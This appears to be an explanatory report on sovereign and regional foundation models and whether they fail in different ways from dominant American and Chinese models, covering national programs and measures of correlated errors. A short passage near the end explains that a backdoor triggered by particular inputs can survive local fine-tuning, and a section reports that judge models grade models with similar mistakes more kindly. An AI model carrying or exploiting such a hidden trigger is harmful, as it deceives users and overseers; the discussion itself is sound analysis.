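# Sovereign and Regional Foundation Models as a Source of AI Diversity

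## What sovereign models are and why their differences matter

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that others can adapt to many tasks. A sovereign model is a foundation model that a country's own institutions develop with local data and present as a national alternative to the dominant foreign ones. A regional model serves a language, such as Arabic, or a group of countries, such as those of Southeast Asia, whoever owns it. Talk of sovereign AI began in European debates on digital policy around 2020. *Sovereign AI in 2025* (Dale, 2025) reports that it spread after Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took it up on an earnings call in November 2023. By late 2026, Europe, the Gulf, India, China, South Korea, Japan, Southeast Asia and Latin America all had programs.

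Sovereign models could be useful beyond their home countries. Much of the world relies on a few American and Chinese models, and people might use separately built ones to catch those models' mistakes or to replace them when they fail. How well sovereign models can serve these purposes depends on how developers build them.

### How developers make a language model

The developer starts with a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are random at first. The design determines how the weights turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, then sets the weights. The model processes passages of text and computer code, and for each token it receives a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability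 of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After every batch, an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

Prelude 9B is the first model from OpenEuroLLM, a consortium co-funded by the European Union. It has 9.1 billion weights and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training adjusted its weights roughly 1.2 million times, using about 8.4 million tokens each time, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy. A model at this stage does little besides continue text. The consortium's launch announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, warns that the model cannot hold a conversation, has no refusal behaviour and should not serve as a chatbot without further training.

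Those abilities come from post-training. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that people or automatic checks score well. This can change a model a lot in a short time. The French company Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Mistral Large 4's score from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer's command line.

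Developers can save money by building on other developers' models. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone may download and modify. A developer can start from one of these, called the base model, and adapt it through continued pre-training, usually on local-language text. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. A model trained "from scratch" takes no weights from any other model, but its developer may still have used a teacher.

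### Control and difference

Nobody has agreed on a test for sovereignty. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, found no accepted definition in the academic literature and turned to policy reports, industry memos and interviews to see how people use the term. They settled on three criteria:

1. Domestic companies or institutions do most of the development, typically in line with a national AI agenda or with public funding.
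2. The training data come from local sources, or the developers select them to reflect the country's languages, culture and values.
3. The developers or their backers present the model, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant, mainly English-centric ones.

None of these concerns the origin of the weights, so Chae and colleagues count Typhoon, a Thai model, and a Nordic model from AI Sweden, although both derive from Llama 3, made by the American company Meta. They also count Mistral's models and Qwen2, from China's Alibaba, and treat only American models as the dominant baseline. That reading is defensible, but Qwen fits it awkwardly because it is a national alternative inside China and also one of the foreign systems to which many other countries want an alternative.

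Dale sets a much higher bar, under which true sovereignty implies control over a system's whole life, from data collection to deployment. On a strict reading, China is arguably the only country that has it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it a mistake to treat sovereignty as all-or-nothing and proposes a spectrum of "partial sovereignty". In India, one of its cases, teams build their own language models, but much of the country's cloud capacity comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google and its graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD.

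All of these definitions are mainly about control, which is separate from how a model behaves. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, presented an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. A country that runs such a model on its own machines can keep it running whatever happens abroad, but the model may still make the same mistakes as MiniMax's other models. Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, sells foreign governments what it calls "sovereign LLM infrastructure", which CSET describes as Chinese models on hardware at the customer's own site. Conversely, a French ministry that queries one American and one Chinese model over the internet gets two systems with different histories but controls neither.

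### Why governments want their own

Dale lists six motives for building sovereign models. Foreign systems may carry backdoors or serve influence operations. Data kept in the country are out of reach of foreign laws. A domestic industry creates jobs and avoids lock-in. A country with its own models has more say over standards of transparency and fairness. Models trained on local data should serve local languages and schools better. And in a war or trade dispute, a foreign supplier may cut off access.

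The importance of each motive varies by place. Gordon finds that Europeans mostly want to protect personal data, that the Middle East and much of Asia are betting on a local industry, and that smaller economies fear being cut off. Pak-Sun Ting, whose Hong Kong company Votee AI makes a Cantonese model, told Gordon that "you don't want to be tethered to anybody else who can turn it off". Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching the model to businesses that also fear losing access to closed AI.

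Some of the reasons for building sovereign models are mundane. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) surveys national projects with Ukraine's interests in mind and describes much ordinary office work among their uses. Serbian researchers built a text model to analyse legal documents, which helps with alignment to EU law. Sweden developed GPT-SW3 partly out of concern that an ageing population would leave the public sector with too few people to write reports. Bulgaria's BgGPT is meant to help in schools.

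The cultural argument attracts the most rhetoric. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Dale points out that Nvidia would sell most of the chips. Chae and colleagues call it a strong assumption that a homegrown model understands its home best, and their tests only partly supported it.

Of Dale's six motives, only cultural representation plainly requires a model to behave differently from the dominant ones. Guarding against backdoors requires at least that someone trustworthy trained the model. A locally run copy of a foreign open-weight model would do much to satisfy the other four. A government can therefore get most of what it wants from a sovereign model while adding very little to the variety of models.

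### The main programs in late 2026

The Chinese laboratories are the hardest to keep up with. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and kept the weights closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). By 4 December it had opened the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Alibaba claims to have beaten models including Kimi K3.1 Pro, from its domestic rival Moonshot, at coding, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Mistral's October comparisons include Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

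Mistral trained Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, from scratch on European infrastructure. Switzerland's Apertus is more open, since the Swiss AI Initiative documents its training data and code as well as its weights. Version 1.5, which handles images and audio, dates from July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. EuroLLM is a separate European research collaboration that comes largely from Portugal, according to Hoeijmakers's *EuroLLM* (2026).

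India's newest entry is Chariot-1, which the government launched on 26 November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the developer was among the first four teams the state's IndiaAI Mission picked to build sovereign models. Japan's flagship is still planned. Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company, announced in October that it would pre-train its own series, provisionally named Sawara, with a small first model due in spring 2027 if all goes well. Stenlund's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* (2026) lists the series' purposes as stronger manufacturing and less dependence on foreign technology in cybersecurity and defence.

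A row without a date or version in the table names a whole family of models.

| Country | Model and latest release | Developer | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Apertus 1.5 (July 2026) | Swiss AI Initiative: EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Fully open model for sovereign AI |
| EU | EuroLLM | Research collaboration rooted in Portugal | Open multilingual model for Europe |
| EU | OpenEuroLLM: Prelude 9B (late 2026) | Consortium with EU co-funding | Open, legally compliant, linguistically diverse models |
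| France | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) | Mistral | AI that customers own and control |
| UAE | Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute | Sovereign AI as national strategy |
| UAE | Jais | G42 and partners | Open model for Arabic |
| UAE | K2 | Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI | Open reasoning models |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | State data authority SDAIA, later Humain | Arabic language and culture |
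| Qatar | Fanar | Qatar Computing Research Institute | Arabic language and culture |
| India | Sarvam | Sarvam AI | Indian languages |
| India | BharatGen | Government-backed consortium | Indian data for a multilingual country |
| India | Chariot-1 (November 2026) | Chariot Artificial Intelligence | India's technological, linguistic and social needs |
| China | Qwen4-Max (November 2026), Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | Alibaba | Artificial general intelligence |
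| China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October 2026) | DeepSeek | Artificial general intelligence |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Moonshot | Artificial general intelligence |
| China | GLM-5.3 (by October 2026) | Zhipu AI | Artificial general intelligence; sovereign systems for export |
| South Korea | National model project (contest under way) | Competing domestic companies | Best homegrown model |
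| Japan | Sawara (planned for 2027) | Sakana AI | Ability to build models from scratch in Japan |
| Singapore | SEA-LION | AI Singapore | Languages and cultures of Southeast Asia |
| Chile and partners | Latam-GPT | National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) | Latin American languages and culture |

### The monoculture argument

In a monoculture, many users depend on the same or nearly the same model. The word comes from farming, where one blight can destroy a whole field of identical plants. Suppose a bank, its insurer and its auditor all use one model to read contracts. If the model misreads a clause, all three make the same mistake, and their agreement looks like evidence that the reading is correct.

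Two models that each err on 10% of inputs will both err on 1% of inputs if their errors are independent, and on 10% if the models are identical. More generally, the share of inputs on which both err is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the error rate of each model and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, this share is 5.5%, so a correlation of 0.5 removes half the benefit of independence. For real models, ρ has to be measured.

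Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even when the shared system doesn't fail. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from one pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluators, who are less accurate but make independent errors. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on a list whose errors already affected the first firm's choice. Its own evaluators would instead assess the remaining candidates independently. They proved that in some cases each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two would hire better people overall if neither used it. Countries that each adopt the strongest available model may face a similar problem, but the proof covers ranking and hiring, not language models.

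A job applicant whom one system wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, unless every employer's system makes the same error. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) compares how often all systems fail the same person with how often that would happen if they failed independently. Systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. For systems built on one shared foundation model, the results were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. National models often share data, weights or both, so the two results are relevant to them.

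The argument for diversity is that teams in Abu Dhabi, Zurich or Bengaluru work with different texts, languages and priorities, so their models might err on different inputs. Disagreement between the models would then be a warning of a possible error. David Ha, Sakana's chief executive, makes a similar point when he says that intelligence belongs to the school of fish and not to the single fish. One of the three pillars of his plan for Japanese AI sovereignty is "orchestration", which combines the world's leading models with Sakana's own. Orchestration can correct one model's error only when another model gets the same input right.

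A sovereign model can serve as a backup without differing much from the dominant model. If a foreign supplier cuts off access, a country needs a good enough model that it controls, and a near copy of the lost one would do very well. But a near copy would probably share any hidden flaw in the dominant model.

### The claim of a common recipe

Sceptics doubt that sovereign models add much diversity. Gordon describes countries that take models, chips and computing power from different sources and adapt the output locally, helped by strong Chinese models that anyone can run for free. Builders have a narrow choice of models to start from. Qwen is the world's most downloaded family of open-weight models, according to Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*, and CSET says Chinese models hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models. In South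 Korea, entrants in a contest to build a homegrown model have ended up in a public dispute over originality.

Sceptics argue that training from scratch does not free a developer from foreign influence. Prelude has its own weights and tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but OpenEuroLLM states that the model closely follows the design of Qwen 3. English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its training mix, and several of its datasets, such as DCLM and Nemotron-CC, come from American research groups. Training only on local text may not be enough either. Chae and colleagues cite Naous and colleagues (2024), who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic.

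Those who expect real differences point out that the remaining 20% of Prelude's mix is still about 2 trillion tokens in other languages. Chariot's developers rebuilt the way their model represents writing, using 350 shared letters for 12 Indian scripts, and IANS reports a gain of 5% to 8% on Indian languages for the same amount of computing. In post-training, developers also choose what a model refuses and which values it favours, and governments have their own views on both.

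The disagreement is about where a model's errors originate. If they come mostly from the design, web text and teacher models that national and dominant models share, a national model will usually be wrong when the dominant ones are. If language, local data and post-training account for a large share of the errors, it will sometimes be right when the dominant ones are wrong. Finding out requires putting the same questions to both kinds of model and comparing their wrong answers, because a list of what went into each model cannot settle the matter.

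## Measuring whether two models fail in the same way

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Statisticians call this correlation φ (phi) when answers are simply right or wrong. By the formula from the monoculture argument, both models fail on 6.4% of the questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

Both models then fail on 64 questions, each fails alone on another 36, and both are right on the other 864. Someone who checks the first model's answers against the second's will find a correct answer for only 36 of the first model's 100 errors. If the errors were independent, they would find one for 90.

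The same arithmetic extends to larger groups. If n models have errors of equal size and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, averaging their answers helps as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Five models at ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.47, independent models. Adding a sixth model of the same kind raises this to 1.50, and adding more cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.67. But if the sixth model's errors were uncorrelated with those of the other five, a plain average of all six would be equivalent to 2.0 independent models, so one different model can help more than any number of similar ones. The formula describes averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes on multiple-choice questions.

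### Scoring a pair of models

The correlation φ does not depend on which wrong answer each model gave. This matters to anyone using one model to check another, because the models still visibly disagree when their wrong answers differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the error agreement rate, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If the two models in the example give the same wrong answer on 48 of their 64 shared failures, their error agreement rate is 0.75. Two models that pick at random among the wrong answers to a question with k options agree with probability 1/(k − 1), so the chance baseline with four options is one third. The rate does not measure how often the models fail together. A pair with only four shared failures in 1,000 questions, three of them with the same wrong answer, would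 also score 0.75.

A measure that covers all the questions has to account for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. At 50% accuracy, the figure is 50%. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look similar even when their errors are unrelated. The usual correction is to subtract the agreement expected by chance, then divide by one minus that expected agreement. In the example, observed agreement is 0.928 and expected agreement is 0.82, which gives 0.108/0.18 = 0.6. The result equals φ whenever the two models have the same error rate.

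Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refine that idea in a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each question, multiply the probability that one model gives an option by the probability that the other gives it. Add these products over all options, then average over the questions. This is the observed agreement.
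2. Work out the agreement expected from independent models, p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂)m. Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give the correct option, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1).
3. Divide the observed agreement minus the expected agreement by one minus the expected agreement.

Using probabilities prevents a near-tie from counting as a full disagreement. Two models that split a pair of options 49 to 51 and 51 to 49 barely differ, even though their top answers are different. If each model in the example puts all its probability on one of four options, observed agreement is 0.912, expected agreement is 0.813 and CAPA is 0.53. CAPA is 0 for independent models and has a maximum of 1.

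Both chance baselines treat every wrong option as equally tempting. Often one option reflects a common misconception and attracts nearly everybody who errs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate that attraction from the answers of all the other models in their study. They also put each question to each model five times. For one question, let c₁(a) be the number of times model 1 gives answer a, n₁ its number of readable answers and y the correct answer, with the same notation for model 2. Their correlated wrong-answer rate is

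CWA = Σ Σ c₁(a)c₂(a) / Σ [n₁n₂ − c₁(y)c₂(y)]

The outer sum in the numerator and the sum in the denominator run over the questions, and the inner sum runs over only the wrong answers. The numerator counts pairings of attempts in which both models give the same wrong answer, and the denominator counts pairings in which at least one model is wrong. With one attempt per question, the example gives 48/136, or about 0.35.

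The expected rate is p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h, where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and h is the average probability that two of the remaining models' wrong answers to the same question match. If h is 0.6, the expected rate is 0.03. Subtracting the expected rate from the observed rate, then dividing by one minus the expected rate, gives a corrected score of 0.33.

| Measure | What counts as a match | Score in the example | Score if independent |
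|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation φ | Both right or both wrong | 0.60 | 0 |
| Error agreement rate | Same wrong answer, among shared failures | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| CAPA | Same answer, right or wrong, beyond chance | 0.53 | 0 |
| Corrected CWA | Same wrong answer where at least one errs, beyond chance | 0.33 | 0 |

The same pair of models can score from 0.33 to 0.75 depending on the measure. Scores from different studies can be compared only if the studies use the same measure.

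### What hundreds of models have in common

Kim and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They used the answers that 349 open-weight models gave to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They also used the answers that 71 models, many of them closed, gave to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford.

On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the mean error agreement rate was 0.42, compared with 0.13 expected by chance. On HELM, with four options, it was 0.60, compared with 0.33. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than expected by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, although neither company has announced any link between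 the models.

A high average proves little by itself, because much of the Hugging Face sample is modified copies of Qwen or Llama. Kim and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how much each feature of a model pair adds to its error agreement rate when the other features stay fixed.

| Term | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: different companies, average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
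| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 |
| Same architecture | +0.076 | No data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.014 | +0.055 |
| The other model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.013 | +0.054 |
| Extra when both are | +0.023 | +0.026 |
| Variation explained | 34% | 61% |

The Hugging Face baseline also assumes different architectures, and at 0.40 it is still three times the chance rate. So sharing a company or architecture explains only a small part of why models fail in the same way. On HELM, two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation better than average have a predicted rate of 0.74. If the same company made both, the predicted rate rises by only 0.02.

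The architecture term is hard to interpret because it relies on a label for the type of code that runs the model. Falcon3, from the United Arab Emirates, and Yi, from China, carry the Llama label, and so do dozens of models that hobbyists made by adjusting Meta's own weights. The 0.076 therefore mixes the effect of a shared design with the effect of shared weights, and only shared weights mean that a model has inherited what another learned.

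Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a subset of the pairings themselves. The models' deviations from the human ratings had a baseline correlation of 0.65, and coming from the same company made no statistically clear difference. They then simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuited to the job, so the gap overstates the harm. Among the arrangements using models, firms hired best when they all used recent, accurate ones, even though those had more correlated errors than a random selection, which complicates the case for diversity.

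Correlated errors also bias the grades that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family, as 71% correct and the stronger Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which has a key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. With accuracy held fixed, every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, including models from other families. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on HELM, where judges accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

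### The accuracy trap

A program that picks answers at random is useless as a check, yet it is perfectly diverse by every measure in the table because its answers are uncorrelated with any model's. Some of the diversity among weak models is misleading in the same way, since many of their mistakes are close to guesses, which scatter across questions and options. Strong models make few such mistakes. Their other mistakes come on questions with a plausible wrong answer, which other strong models are likely to choose too.

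This problem matters for national models because many of them are less accurate than the leading models. In the Hugging Face sample, the best Falcon3 model scored 44%, South Korea's EXAONE 3.5 41% and Poland's Bielik 34%, while Qwen2.5-72B scored 60%. Any of the three would probably look different from Qwen even if its developers had used the same data. Adjusting for chance does not fully solve the problem. CAPA and the error agreement rate remove the agreement that comes from being right, but they still treat a wrong guess the same as a considered mistake.

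Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with the models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Comparing models only across developers excluded most pairs in which one model was adapted from the other. The trend was stronger among models with post-training than among base models, so post-training may play some part. A preliminary check of models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that nearly all language models use, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to add diversity.

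Some of the convergence may come from the tests rather than from shared blind spots. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as making the same mistake, and this will happen more often with strong models than with weak ones. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose the closer ones more often. Question difficulty seems to explain little, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions.

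A low similarity score for a national model means little until someone compares the model with others that are equally accurate. Part of the difference will probably disappear as the model improves.

### Similar wording and shared failure

Tieman and Markou looked for a way to predict shared failures without knowing how anyone built the models. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. A compression program then measured how far one model's text helped to shorten another's. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x and C(xy) the compressed length of two texts joined together, the distance between them is

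[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Texts that share many patterns have a small distance between them. Some of that closeness comes only from using the same characters equally often. To correct for this, the researchers scrambled each text, measured the distance again and removed the part of the original distance that the scrambled versions explained.

They then compared these distances with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, including mathematics, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. More distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, most strongly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Mean corrected CWA fell from 0.167 among the least distant pairs to 0.086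 among the most distant.

Halving the shared failures would be useful, but a correlation of −0.216 explains only about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after controlling for accuracy and meaning. Even the most distant pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. The result also depends on the scrambling step. Without that step, and controlling only for accuracy, the correlation becomes positive (+0.10). Nobody has yet shown that choosing distant models makes a group more reliable.

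Similarity of meaning was a much worse predictor. Mean corrected CWA was 0.141 for the pairs closest in meaning and 0.139 for those furthest apart. The best-known evidence that language models are all alike relies on similarity of meaning. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Country of origin seemed to make little difference, as DeepSeek-V3 had a similarity of 0.81 with GPT-4o and 0.82 with Qwen-Max, a fellow Chinese model.

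These percentages should be compared with a baseline above zero, because answers to the same prompt score as similar even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured pairs of such answers and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs above 0.8, the main threshold in the dispute. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style. But same-prompt pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so this baseline doesn't account for all of the similarity. Neither team collected human answers for comparison.

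Different models converge on the same idea in at least one case. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers involved a river. This is a fair worry for literature, but a ministry can learn little from it about whether a second model would catch a mistake in a contract, because metaphors and advertisements have no wrong answers that two models could both give.

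### Forecasts and everyday calculations

Forecasting questions have right answers, but nobody knows them when the questions are asked. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) took 568 settled yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every event, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability to get the error. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Human forecasters typically show correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites. Taken at face value, a correlation of 0.77 means the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

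The figure is weaker evidence of a common flaw than it appears, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes, and this alone produces a high correlation. If two programs independently chose probabilities evenly at random between 0 and 1, for questions of which half turned out yes, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.75. A fair test would need human forecasts on the same 568 questions, scored in the same way. The study's better evidence of a common flaw is that all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. All three are American, so the study cannot show whether a model from elsewhere would make the same mistake.

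*The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda et al., 2025) is a small arithmetic test of five chatbots, one of them Chinese. It used 500 practical calculations, such as loan balances and body mass index, and checked the answers against an online calculator. Accuracy ranged from 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Between pairs of models, the correlation in right and wrong answers was 0.38 to 0.65.

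The Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most correlated errors of any pair, while two American models, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the least correlated. For two models with different error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation φ, the joint failure rate is p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). By this formula, Claude and DeepSeek both failed on about 42% of the questions, compared with 26% if their errors were independent, and ChatGPT-5 and Gemini both failed on about 28%, compared with 19%.

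DeepSeek's one peculiar weakness was in biology and chemistry, where it solved 10.5% of the problems while the other models solved between 40% and 61%. Such a gap makes the American models useful for checking DeepSeek, but not the other way around. The benchmark is too small to support broad conclusions about Chinese models, and its correlations ignore whether two models gave the same wrong answer. Its strict rounding rule also counts many near misses as errors. Still, its results don't support the idea that a Chinese model's errors are less correlated with those of American models.

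### Country of origin as a predictor

The samples in these studies contain more sovereign and regional models than their authors draw attention to.

| Study | Sovereign, regional and Chinese models in the sample |
|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Falcon3 (UAE), EXAONE 3.5 (South Korea), Bielik (Poland), Sahabat-AI (Indonesia), Mistral (France), Qwen, Yi, InternLM and DeepSeek (China) |
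| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Mistral, Qwen, Yi, DeepSeek |
| Goel and colleagues, judging test | Falcon3, Mistral and Qwen, among others |
| Tieman and Markou | Mistral Nemo, Qwen3-VL, Seed 1.6 and a DeepSeek model built on Llama, among others |
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen and DeepSeek, among others |
| Spiro | None |
| Herambourg and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.2 |

Neither of Kim and colleagues' lists includes Apertus, EuroLLM, Jais, ALLaM, Sarvam or Latam-GPT. More importantly, none of these studies tested whether country of origin predicts correlated errors, and it appears nobody else has. Kim and colleagues' full regressions include company, architecture, size, model generation and accuracy, but not country.

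A first attempt would be easy, because Kim and colleagues have published their data and a researcher could add a column recording whether the two models in each pair come from the same country. But the result would be unreliable. HELM's 71 models include 20 French or Chinese ones, but all eight French models come from Mistral, so the regression could not separate the effect of being French from the effect of being made by Mistral. The Hugging Face sample has the same problem for the UAE, South Korea and Indonesia, with only one developer from each.

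A proper test would include several developers from each of many countries and match their models with American and Chinese ones of similar accuracy and age. Every model would answer the same questions several times, to separate consistent errors from random ones. The researcher would compute corrected CWA for each pair of models and regress it on whether they come from different countries. The regression would also control for company, architecture, each model's accuracy, and whether the models share base weights or a teacher. Without the controls for shared weights and teachers, a Thai model adapted from Llama would be counted as evidence of how development in Thailand affects errors, even though it may have inherited many of its errors from Llama.

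The number of models would limit precision much more than the number of pairs. Tieman and Markou had 703 pairs but only 38 models, and they attribute 61% to 85% of the variation in the ranking of shared failures to traits of individual models. They therefore resampled whole models, not pairs, to calculate their margins of error. A study of countries should resample whole developers.

The size of the effect would matter as much as its existence. If pairing models from different countries lowered the error agreement rate by 0.02, the size of the company effect on HELM, a pair would go from 0.60 to 0.58 and no user would notice. The choice of questions could also hide a real difference. Both leaderboards in Kim and colleagues' study use questions from an English-language academic test whose subjects include US foreign policy. These questions cover little of what an Emirati or Polish model has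 learned about its own country and language, so the comparison would also need questions in local languages and on local subjects.

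## National models built on foreign weights

The Thai, Basque and Latin American teams behind Typhoon, Latxa and Latam-GPT all built on Meta's Llama, though this isn't apparent from the models' names. A developer can keep a whole foreign model, a single part of one, or anything in between.

### From a new name to new weights

| Approach | What stays foreign | What the developer can change | Examples |
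|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Everything | The name and the standing instructions | Any relabelled copy |
| Fine-tuning: short further training, mostly on sample answers | Tokenizer, nearly all knowledge | Style, refusals, skill at chosen tasks | K2 Think, Namazu |
| Continued pre-training, usually followed by fine-tuning | Usually the tokenizer, most general knowledge | Fluency in local languages, local facts | Latam-GPT, Poro 2, Swallow |
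| Using one foreign component | That component's weights | Everything else | Naver's contest entry |
| Training from scratch | No weights | All weights | ALIA-40b, Apertus |

Adaptation uses the same procedure as pre-training but starts from trained weights, so the model tends to keep what it has already learned unless the new text bears on it. For example, if a base model has learned the wrong safe dose of a medicine, training it on millions of Basque documents that never mention the medicine will improve its Basque but probably leave the error in place.

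Hidden flaws can survive for the same reason. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary local text won't contain the trigger, so training on it doesn't directly discourage the behaviour. Further training might weaken a backdoor by accident, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check.

National models often add little training compared with what the base model already had. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. AMD Silo AI's *Poro 2 70B Base Model Card* reports that the Finnish model was trained on another 165 billion, about 1.1% as many, in a mix that includes English, code and mathematics as well as Finnish. HiTZ's *Latxa Llama 3.1 70B Instruct v2 FP8*, the card for a Basque model, lists a corpus of 4.2 billion tokens, or 0.03% of Llama 3.1's total. These percentages understate the influence of local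 text, since recent training counts for more than its share of tokens, but they give a sense of how much a national model inherits from its base.

Developers also try to preserve the base model's abilities. Training on one kind of text can erode abilities that aren't needed for that text, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually guard against this by mixing English, code and mathematics into the local-language text, which probably preserves many of the base model's mistakes too. Sakana AI reports that Namazu, its Japanese model, keeps the high scores of its base, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, and beats it on tests of Japanese and of political neutrality. This is good for customers, but Namazu may be less useful for a second opinion on Kimi's calculations if it has inherited the same errors. Only a comparison of the two models' wrong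 answers could settle how many they share.

Developers usually keep the original model's tokenizer because the model's weights include a separate list of numbers for each token. A tokenizer made mainly for English may cut a Thai or Tamil word into many pieces, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process. Developers can extend the vocabulary, but they must then train a new list of numbers for each token they add.

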